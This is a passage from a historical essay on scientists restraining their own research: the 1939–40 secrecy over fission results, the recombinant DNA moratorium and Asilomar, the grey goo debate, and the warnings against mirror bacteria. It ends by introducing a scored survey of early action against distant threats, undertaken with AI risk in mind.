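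In February an American news service, Science Service, had reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect, but a later release mistakenly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the American one. The French concluded that the secret was already leaking and cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. Szilard explained the error and asked again, but Joliot-Curie replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

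In its next paper, published in *Nature* on 22 April, his group reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. Pegram had by then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to press. Two days after the French paper appeared, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. The education ministry held a conference on uranium on 29 April. By September, Badash and colleagues report, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted solely to fission. The French paper led British physicists to alert their government.

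Weart says that the campaign came "within an inch of success", which may be generous. German chemists had discovered fission, and in June a physicist in Berlin, Siegfried Flügge, published a calculation suggesting that uranium could explode violently. The campaign would probably have gained some time, but it could not have kept German physicists from asking whether uranium could explode.

In the spring of 1939 the first atomic bomb was about six years away, although hardly anyone involved expected it so soon. Bohr said in April that making one would take "the entire efforts of a country". According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists generally thought the next generation would build such a weapon, if anyone did. So those who joined the campaign did so without believing that a bomb was imminent. Weisskopf recalled that he and his friends were very afraid of the Nazis and knew the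 effort was hopeless, but thought they had to try.

### The screening of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, including the French group that had refused to do so in April. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, carried on much as before. Both groups had read the same papers, which makes this close to a natural experiment, and whether their country was at war mattered more than what they knew about uranium.

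Szilard kept trying in America. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his paper arguing that a nuclear reactor had a good chance of working. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold his doctoral thesis. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names and would lose the most. The government committee on uranium was little help, and at its April meeting an admiral suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

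The most important measurement concerned carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. Later that year German scientists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon would not work. They turned to deuterium, which was scarce, and never got enough of it.

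In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. Physicists later named it plutonium, and it fuelled the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official system for withholding papers was under way, although the government had no such plan. Turner asked the journal to delay his paper, partly because he believed others were already delaying theirs.

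Then the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley describing the first step in the process Turner had predicted. McMillan and Abelson had not noticed its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain criticised them for publishing the result, although only a year earlier Fermi had thought it wrong to withhold one. The lapse also showed that goodwill was not enough, and that somebody who understood the whole subject needed to read papers before they were published.

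Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin who had talked at length with Szilard and Wigner, took on that job. He sat on a committee linked to the National Academy of Sciences, and in June 1940 he began writing to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee would release the harmless ones and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the sensitive papers later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks his committee was screening fission research throughout the United States without government help. When Glenn Seaborg's group submitted letters to the *Physical Review* on its discovery of plutonium, the details stayed out of print until after the war (Inference, 2021).

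Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed, for several reasons. Editors respected his position, and he worked through the journals, so he did not have to win over each laboratory separately. He offered authors delayed credit. He also wrote while German troops were defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

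The first bomb was then five years away. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain had calculated that spring that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium would be enough for a bomb, but even in 1941 American officials thought one would probably be too difficult to build during the war. American physicists therefore accepted nearly complete censorship as the enemy came closer, before most of them thought the weapon was close.

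The people who set up the secrecy system thought it would be temporary. Wellerstein describes how self-censorship by individuals became censorship by journals, then civilian government secrecy, and by 1943 military secrecy. After the war, former bomb scientists campaigned against the secrecy. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012) describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in 1945 to work out how the bomb functioned and publish what they learned. Their book was ready in early 1946, which displeased the War Department.

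### A race with a rival that had dropped out

The physicists tried to limit who had the knowledge, but their norm did nothing to discourage building a weapon. Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany while speeding up research in Britain and the United States. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Wellerstein argued in an interview with Grace that the letter led only to a small committee, although popular accounts often trace the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, to it. He places the turning point in 1941, when British scientists convinced Vannevar Bush, who coordinated American defence research, that a bomb was feasible. The programme moved towards production in late 1942 and eventually cost $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate.

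Germany's leaders had already decided, in June 1942, against a full-scale bomb programme, which would have taken years and used materials and labour they needed elsewhere. Secrecy had kept American results from the Germans, but German secrecy also kept the Allies from learning how little Germany was doing, and many of the physicists building the American bomb still believed they were competing with Hitler.

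In 1939, Germany had the only military office of its kind. Badash and colleagues conclude that scientists overestimated German science and technology but were justified at the time in fearing the threat. The more serious failure came later, when the work continued even though the reason for it had weakened. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that by 1943 the fear of a German atomic bomb was fading and many of the project's scientists had begun to worry about an arms race after the war.

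The effect of the secrecy is uncertain. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. MIRI more cautiously concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI's judgement seems more accurate. With the right figure for carbon, German physicists might have built a reactor sooner, but they would still have needed an enormous industrial effort that their government had declined to make.

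### The experiment Berg did not do

In 1970 the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry genes into animal cells. He suggested that his graduate student Janet Mertz find out whether bacteria would also take up the virus's genes. SV40 could make human cells in a laboratory dish cancerous, and the bacterium they chose, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. The laboratory strain supposedly could not survive outside a culture dish, but microbiologists feared that it might come into contact with related bacteria in the human gut and create a health hazard.

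Several of them urged Berg in 1971 to call off the experiment, and early in 1972 he did. His group joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA that year but did not put the result into living bacteria. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, attributes the disagreement partly to training. Many early researchers in the field were biochemists or molecular biologists who had never learned how to avoid infecting themselves, while microbiologists were used to rules about laboratory design and protective equipment. An established safety norm thus reached the new field because its researchers had started using organisms from microbiology.

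Andrew Lewis of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases faced a similar choice a few months later. He had created hybrids of SV40 and a human virus, and colleagues began asking for samples. Scientists normally share such material once they have published on it, but Lewis wanted to send it only to people who understood the risks and had suitable laboratories. He asked the institute's director what to do, and the director agreed that he should limit distribution, which let Lewis refuse a colleague without seeming merely uncooperative.

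In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California to discuss the hazards of using viruses in research. They agreed that they knew little about the risks of recombinant DNA and should learn more before working with it on a large scale. Making recombinant DNA then became much easier. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky ends", which can join with the ends of other DNA cut the same way. By mid-1973 he and colleagues at Stanford had used bacteria to copy DNA from a frog.

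Boyer described the work at a conference that summer. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that people there saw at once how many questions the method could answer, and also began to worry. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the meeting's two chairs made their letter public. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, and in July 1974 the committee asked scientists to hold off on certain experiments until an international conference could assess them. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

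Some biologists thought the moratorium unnecessary, but they all observed it. The call had several advantages over Szilard's. Its signatories included many of the best-known molecular biologists, whereas the French had thought they were hearing from two obscure refugees. The committee made its request publicly, so each laboratory knew that the others had received it. The pause would last only until a conference a few months away, and if everyone stopped together, nobody would lose a lead. For many laboratories this resembled the Stag Hunt described earlier, in which caution is the better choice as long as the others are likely to be cautious too.

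### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 people came to Asilomar in February 1975. Most were scientists, from many countries, but lawyers, officials and journalists also came. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reports that the organisers invited twelve journalists, possibly because they feared accusations of a cover-up after Watergate. The organisers left genetic engineering of humans and military uses off the agenda. They also scheduled talks on the new science, partly because they thought scientists would get bored if they heard only about risks.

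The participants had almost no data. Some argued that a laboratory-made organism would be too weak to compete in nature, as many mutants are. Others imagined what might happen if a new trait spread through the bacteria in everyone's gut. Most of them lacked the knowledge of infectious disease and epidemiology needed to assess these possibilities. They could not agree on how large the risk was, but they agreed to match precautions to a rough estimate of it. The conference's summary statement set out four levels of precaution.

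| Level of risk | What the experiment might produce | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be very small | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | A new organism unlikely to be more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets |
| Moderate | An organism that could plausibly cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
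| High | An organism that could cause severe harm | Airlocks, showers, treatment of all air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria that cannot spread |

Frog DNA, for example, could usually go into bacteria at the low level. Random pieces of mammalian DNA needed the moderate level, because they might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The most original precaution was to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, which provided a second barrier if a leak or a careless technician let them past the airlock. Biologists still had to develop suitable strains, so the rule delayed some experiments after the moratorium ended. The conference ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

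The prominent scientists James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted against the final document, but the conference approved it by a large majority. Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind. Grace lists legal liability and the threat of legislation among the factors that seem to have influenced the outcome. Scientists who ignored the danger risked lawsuits, and if they produced no rules themselves, Congress might write stricter ones, a kind of threat known as the shadow of hierarchy.

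In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines based on the recommendations. The restraint had begun as a request from respected colleagues, but it was now a condition of NIH funding, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. Scientists without NIH funding, including those at companies, followed the guidelines voluntarily.

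Residents near a laboratory had no such say. When Harvard University planned to build one for moderate-risk experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, some of its own biologists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci supported them. The city council held its first hearing on the day the NIH released its guidelines. In July it asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier work for three months, and the city then appointed a review board of residents who did no such research. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with additional safeguards, and the council wrote these recommendations into law.

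### Three readings after fifty years

Scientists in other fields soon began to say they needed their own Asilomar. Climate engineering researchers met at Asilomar in 2010, and a 2017 meeting there produced the Asilomar AI Principles. Biologists, ethicists and others gathered there in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, and disagreed about what the original conference was an example of.

Some saw it as a model of scientific responsibility because researchers had noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, stopped voluntarily, and designed rules that could change as they learned more. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the years, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on the work. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible without data. The good safety record only weakly supports this favorable view, because if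 the experiments were harmless, they would have been just as safe without the guidelines.

Others saw needless disruption. Boyer and Cohen, whose work had made the technique practical, both criticised the process. Scientists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unnatural than they had seemed. Berg himself provided the most awkward evidence for defenders of the conference when he said in 2015 that most of the committee had privately thought the experiments carried "little or no risk", but that "nobody could say zero risk". If he remembered correctly, the field adopted a burdensome norm without widespread alarm. The decision may still have been right, since, as Price argues, even an unlikely harm can justify precautions if it is large enough. The precautions were partly worthwhile in any case. Berg later counted better physical safety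 in laboratories among the conference's most important effects, and the field had been filling with newcomers who knew little about laboratory safety.

A third group thought the conference had shut out the public. Scientists had defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which they were qualified to solve, and had excluded questions about what the research was for. Peterson writes that politically active scientists were divided even before 1975. All of them wanted open discussion, but the more radical ones also wanted ordinary people to help choose which research to pursue, while reformers thought scientists should take the lead because they understood the risks. What happened in Cambridge gives some support to the radicals' view. Residents without specialist training learned enough about the subject to make a sensible decision, and they did not impose the ban that many scientists had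 feared.

Military use was also a real concern. The Soviet Union spent the 1970s building the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders wrongly believed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons. A conference of biologists in California could hardly have stopped it. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, has also said that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones. But leaving military use out of the discussion helped the participants reach agreement in a few days, and it limited what the agreement covered.

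All three readings concern a technology that scientists already had. Berg's group could make the DNA molecule and had only to put it into bacteria. By the time of the moratorium, researchers in many laboratories could do the experiments on the list, and any harm might have followed within months. People discussed genetic engineering in the 1950s and 1960s, when it was still speculative, but didn't agree on any restraint. Asilomar is therefore a weak precedent for a danger that is decades away. Genetic engineering of human beings, which was much more distant in 1975, was one of the subjects the organisers left off the agenda.

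## Two technologies warned about long before they could be built

The physicists of 1939 and the biologists of 1974 had results to withhold or experiments to stop, but two later warnings concerned things that nobody could yet make. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might destroy life on Earth, and many leading nanotechnology researchers came to reject the idea. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating bacteria out of mirror-image molecules, and hundreds of scientists and other experts supported them over the following year. Both dangers were at least a decade away, so distance alone cannot explain why the warnings were received so differently.

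### A machine that copies itself

Drexler was a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he published *Engines of Creation*. The book described "assemblers", tiny machines that would control which molecules reacted by positioning them precisely. The journalist Rudy Baum (2003) recounts in *Nanotechnology* that Drexler expected assemblers to build almost anything without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open the solar system to settlement.

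An assembler could also build another assembler. If one device copied itself every hour, and every copy did the same, there would be almost 17 million of them after a day. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) quotes Drexler's description of artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People who followed the subject called this the grey goo problem.

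Drexler thought assemblers were inevitable, and he wanted society to prepare for them rather than asking anyone to stop. For example, he proposed building defensive machines that would attack dangerous replicators much as an immune system attacks germs. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to promote this preparation. In February 1999, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored a workshop in Monterey, California, where twelve people, including Drexler, began drafting safety guidelines.

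The most important rule in the version that the Foresight Institute published in June 2000 was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could make a replicator depend on a broadcast signal or an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, or program it to stop working on a certain date. They could also encrypt its building instructions so that any copying error would scramble them completely. A machine with scrambled instructions could not build a working copy, so replicators could not evolve as bacteria do, by surviving small genetic changes and passing them on.

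The Foresight Institute's guidelines were modelled on the NIH rules for recombinant DNA, but Foresight had no grants to withdraw from anyone who ignored them. It hoped that organisations sponsoring the research would adopt the guidelines, and suggested cheaper insurance for developers who complied. It was wary of a ban, because even a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. In 2004 Foresight added scorecards for companies and regulators to rate their own compliance.

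Nobody was building a replicator, so developers could obey the central rule without changing anything they did.

### Joy's call to give up research

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, is an example of how a forecast can affect concern about a technology. At a Foresight conference in 1989 he said that scientists could not simply do their work and ignore the ethical issues. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to software for the internet. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He now thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

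Joy's essay, published in *Wired* in April 2000, covered robotics and genetic engineering as well as nanotechnology, because all three could produce things that copied themselves. He thought they were also harder to contain than nuclear weapons, since small groups could use them without rare materials or large facilities, and companies had commercial reasons to develop them. He had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, but the prospect of human-level computing power in about thirty years made him wonder whether his tools would help build a replacement for humanity.

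His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting both the development of technologies that were too dangerous and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Checking that companies had given up a line of commercial research would be much harder, because it would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and engineers willing to report violations even if they suffered for it.

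Joy complained that many people who knew about the dangers were "strangely silent". When he pressed them, they said that experts had written about all this before and that universities were full of bioethicists studying it. These people had heard the warning, and some may have believed it, but they thought dealing with the dangers was another profession's job.

The Foresight Institute invited Joy to a workshop in May 2000 and took up his suggestion about insurance, but not his proposal of relinquishment. Neil Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) argued that nanotechnology might greatly reduce poverty and disease, and that this possibility should not be given up lightly, "particularly by those least affected". Joy and the institute agreed about the danger but asked developers for very different sacrifices.

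### Fingers, enzymes and frightened children

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-like molecules of carbon, and was a leading advocate of a national research programme in nanotechnology. In the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, he argued that assemblers were physically impossible. He reasoned that a machine would have to guide many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its "fingers", being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

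Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three other letters. He first objected that Smalley had attacked a design nobody had proposed. Drexler wrote that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules and would not need fingers to hold individual atoms. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, don't need such fingers either, and nor do enzymes.

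Smalley replied that a reactive molecule has several atoms to control, so the problem would get worse. If the assembler worked like an enzyme, it would need water and could not make steel, copper or silicon crystals. If it worked without water, it would rely on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler then explained that he meant something more like a factory, with computers, conveyors and positioning devices but no enzymes or roaming robots. Atoms would stay attached to their neighbours during a reaction, and careful positioning would prevent most unwanted encounters between molecules. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or build something else. He said the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems* had withstood ten years of scrutiny.

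Smalley still wasn't persuaded. He agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler and Smalley disagreed mainly about how many reactions a machine could control by position alone. Calculations could make an answer more or less plausible, but only experiments could settle the question, and neither man described a working assembler or an experiment that ruled one out. Smalley gave good reasons to think building an assembler would be extremely hard, but he overreached when he wrote that Drexler had implicitly agreed it was impossible by failing to supply a working strategy.

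Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the exchange as boundary work, in which each man tried to define what counted as nanotechnology. They argue that the magazine and similar publications also took part, by reducing a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing camps. This framing attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas. It also left little room for chemists who thought assemblers unlikely but worth examining.

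### From grey goo to nanoparticles

The debate did not bring Drexler's proposals closer to government support. The Foresight Institute's *let the nanotech wars begin*, which is sympathetic to him, reports that the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's research programme, considered his ideas too far out for even a feasibility study. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis, also sympathetic, describes an industry advocate dismissing them as "fantasies". But it also says that politicians were voting for nanotechnology because they hoped for molecular manufacturing, and had little interest in products such as stain-resistant trousers. If that is right, the field was benefiting from what Drexler had promised even though it disowned his warnings.

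Others, meanwhile, were warning of a more ordinary danger. Companies had begun to sell materials containing particles less than 100 nanometres across, and nobody knew enough about what these did inside the body. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials, as Reason's critical article *The Smaller the Better* reports. The group also opposed molecular manufacturing, even in the laboratory, until society understood it better.

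The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) describes a workshop at which many participants thought self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible. Some experts there wanted more research on whether nanotubes and other particles could harm people. The following July, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for rules to limit exposure. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark".

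By then Drexler had also changed his position. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction", although he still thought that advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers did not need a general-purpose replicator that could find its own energy. Jacobstein compared a part removed from a nanofactory to a light bulb taken out of its socket, because both would be inert.

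Jacobstein's 2006 guidelines treat nanoparticles and replicators as separate problems. Workers might inhale nanoparticles or absorb them through the skin, and industrial hygiene and updated regulations could deal with most of that risk. Accidental grey goo had become much less likely, but a skilled group might still deliberately build a replicator as a weapon. Drexler's critics had been right to doubt that grey goo would arise by accident, though many doubted it because they thought replicators were impossible, whereas Drexler came to think they were unnecessary.

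### Weak claim or unwelcome claim

One explanation for the field's response is that Drexler's claim was technically weak. Smalley's objections, the opinions at the Royal Society's workshop and the absence of a working device all support this. Chemists who considered assemblers impossible had no reason to work on rules for them.

Smalley's doubts about the chemistry do not explain the timing or tone of his criticism very well. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and told Drexler that it had started his own journey in nanotechnology. His article in *Scientific American* appeared ten years later, seventeen months after Joy's essay had made the dangers famous. The Foresight Institute, which had a stake in the dispute, accused him of trying to protect government funding. Smalley's own words give the accusation some support. In a remark that Drexler quoted back to him, he had urged people not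 to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" frighten them away from nanotechnology, and said that the national programme should go forward. Baum also reports that Smalley thought speculation about dangers threatened public support.

Smalley may have sincerely wanted to calm people as well. In his last letter he described a talk to about 700 school students near Houston, who had written essays on nanotechnology beforehand. He read the best thirty, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. If he believed the danger was imaginary, he had good reason to say so publicly, whether or not he needed grants.

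Some researchers asked for more research on toxic nanoparticles, even though talk of them threatened products already on sale. This suggests that researchers who resisted other warnings were not merely protecting their money. Scientists could test nanoparticles in the laboratory, and regulators could adapt existing rules to them. Businesses had their own reason to be careful. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, quote an Intel executive who told Congress that nanotechnology must not repeat the history of genetically modified crops, whose makers had paid too little attention to safety and then faced a public backlash.

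A 2006 incident in Germany showed that the executive had reason to worry. Dozens of people complained of breathing problems after using a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano, and several went to hospital. Campaigners called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. The German government then announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology, and public concern soon faded.

The technical doubts are probably enough to explain why most chemists did not study grey goo, but the threat to funding and public support better explains why a leading chemist campaigned against the idea. Even so, a small chance of such a large disaster could have justified a modest independent review, by Huw Price's argument about low-probability catastrophes. But Drexler wanted more than a modest review. He compared a failure to develop molecular manufacturing to "unilateral disarmament", and he wanted the review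 to be the first step towards a major engineering programme, so officials who turned him down were rejecting a request for research money as well as a warning.

James Lewis (2009) gave a simpler reason why no working norm emerged: unlike the biologists at Asilomar, nanotechnologists did not yet have the technology the rules covered. He thought self-replicating machines were still decades away and that none of the next decade's research depended on rules about them. He also repeated the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt's criticism that nearly half of the Foresight guidelines dealt with self-replication, although the drafters considered it unnecessary. Lewis thought this focus distracted people from harder questions, such as how the intelligence controlling these systems would behave.

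### Life in the mirror

Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed. The two forms are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and neither can replace the other. DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars, and natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. Enzymes and immune systems evolved to work with these forms.

Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some molecules. The body breaks these down more slowly, which can make them useful as medicines. They do not multiply, and *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates their risks as low. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built entirely from mirror-image molecules, and it would multiply. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the predators that keep natural bacteria in check might be unable to consume it. It could then spread through people, animals, crops and wild ecosystems,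 none of which would have had a chance to adapt.

In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in the journal *Science*, accompanied by a 299-page technical report. The group urged researchers, funders, companies and governments to develop safeguards, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025). No one had created mirror bacteria, and doing so would probably take at least another ten years, though a concerted effort costing between $500 million and $1 billion might shorten that.

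Some of the scientists who now oppose creating mirror bacteria had worked towards it themselves. Their change of mind matters more than a signature from someone who was never interested, because they gave up their own goal. Critics could easily dismiss Joy, a computer scientist writing about chemistry, as ignorant of the science or hostile to it, but that was hard to do with these scientists.

In 2025 Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the mirror life scientists' analysis and supported its key findings. Hundreds of scientists, ethicists, security experts and officials backed the call for safeguards at meetings in Asilomar and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Scientists met again in Manchester in September to discuss which research the rules should forbid. The mirror life group had an independent review within about a year, while Drexler was still asking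 for one in 2003 as a "long-overdue first step".

In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to create mirror bacteria. They wanted public and private funders, particularly the largest, to promise not to pay for such work, since a researcher turned down by one funder might find another. They also wanted an international code of conduct, followed by government policies that would make creating mirror bacteria impossible. The UN board recommended a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could cross them.

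### What the dissenters dispute

Not everyone accepts the warning. Ed Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that by June 2026 some scientists wanted to ban any research that could lead to mirror life, while others thought safely managed work could still bring important medical advances. One expert told him he did not take the threat seriously at all because nobody had come close to making such an organism, but another was terrified that one might escape.

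Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, stressed that a mirror cell could live only if its enzymes, genetic material, membranes and metabolism all had the opposite handedness and worked together. He accepted that a mirror bacterium might evade biological defences, but said nobody knows whether it would survive or compete outside carefully controlled conditions.

This is a fair objection to the claim that mirror bacteria would certainly cause a catastrophe, but a weaker one to a ban on creating them. If scientists cannot tell whether an organism would die in the soil or spread around the world, making one to find out would be reckless. The biologists at Asilomar also lacked data, but they could begin with low-risk experiments and learn from them. Cuéllar and colleagues expect that containment and countermeasures would probably fail with mirror bacteria, so an early mistake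 might be irreversible.

The medical objection depends on how early in the research a ban begins. Mirror bacteria would be most clearly useful for producing mirror-image drugs, but chemists can already make mirror molecules without them, so Cuéllar and colleagues think a ban on the bacteria would do little harm to medicine. But researchers have already made several mirror components, and the UN board warns that further progress could make a complete organism cheaper and easier to build. Banning only the final step would affect almost nobody and allow that progress to continue. An earlier ban would offer more protection, but it would also stop useful research by people who have no wish to create a living cell.

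### Why one warning travelled further

The differences between the cases go well beyond the strength of the evidence.

| | Self-replicating nanotechnology | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | Drexler, who promoted the technology, and later Joy, a computer scientist | 38 prominent scientists |
| Expected distance | About 20 years (Joy); decades (Lewis) | At least 10 years |
| Current work to give up | Almost none under Foresight's rules; potentially whole fields under Joy's | Almost none for the bacteria; more if the rules cover earlier steps |
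| Forbidden act | Building a replicator able to copy itself in nature | Creating a living mirror bacterium |
| Who backed the effort | Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing | Scientific meetings, the Carnegie Endowment and a UN advisory board |

The gap in time is a poor explanation. At the 5% discount rate used earlier, a harm 10 years away counts for about 61% of its full size, and one 20 years away for about 38%. That might make people somewhat less worried about assemblers, but it would not make them laugh at the idea. Many chemists, however, thought assemblers could never be built.

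Who gave the warnings mattered more. Drexler asked chemists to believe both that his machines would work and that they might cause a catastrophe, and he led the institute that published the safety rules. A sceptic could take his warning as an advertisement, since a technology powerful enough to consume the biosphere would also deserve a large budget. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy institute that held a meeting on mirror life, had no mirror organism to promote, and the scientists who had given up their own plans were arguing against their former interests.

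It also helped that people had little to give up by agreeing not to make mirror bacteria. Relinquishment would have required companies to abandon profitable research, and Joy did not say exactly where they should stop. The Foresight guidelines were much less demanding, but even the term "replicator" covered many kinds of machine. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle listed 137 design properties in which replicators could differ, and Jacobstein still wanted to allow some that could not survive on their own. A living mirror bacterium is easier to define, and few people had a reason to want one. Cuéllar and colleagues present this lack of demand as an advantage over the case of nuclear weapons, which made the countries that had them more powerful.

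Agreement is also less informative when it requires no sacrifice, and most supporters of the ban on mirror bacteria have given up nothing. Cuéllar and colleagues expect some scientists to defend their own research even if the results would help someone create mirror bacteria. The physicists of 1939 broadly agreed that a Nazi bomb would be terrible, but that agreement was not enough to keep them from publishing their papers.

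In late 2026, the opinion of their colleagues is the main thing holding scientists to the mirror life norm. The UN board can advise governments but cannot stop an experiment. In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues were still urging funders to make commitments and described the red lines as "not yet clear", and in June 2026 some scientists were still campaigning for a ban. A researcher who announced a plan to create a mirror bacterium would now meet strong disapproval and probably have trouble finding money, but there is no agreed rule for researchers who want to make another useful mirror enzyme.

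## What comparisons across many cases show

Nanotechnology and mirror life differed in so many ways that nobody can tell from those two cases alone which difference mattered most. Comparing more cases might separate the causes, and two researchers have tried this with AI in mind. One looked for people who had prepared for a danger decades ahead, and the other looked for conditions that help scientists and companies restrain themselves.

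### Scoring foresight

For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for people who had tackled a severe and complicated problem decades early, while most scientists were unconcerned and there was little chance to learn from mistakes. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, chose these conditions because efforts to reduce AI risk seemed to face them. The group gathered 20 possible cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. A high rating meant the case resembled AI risk on that criterion, so a case with plenty of feedback got a low rating for feedback.

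The overall score was a weighted average of the seven ratings.

| Criterion | Weight | Most it can add to a score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Action many years in advance | 20 | 4.5 |
| Little feedback | 10 | 2.3 |
| Complex prediction | 5 | 1.1 |
| Novel threat | 3 | 0.7 |
| Severe threat | 2 | 0.5 |
| Little concern among scientists | 2 | 0.5 |
| Solution useful only against this threat | 2 | 0.5 |

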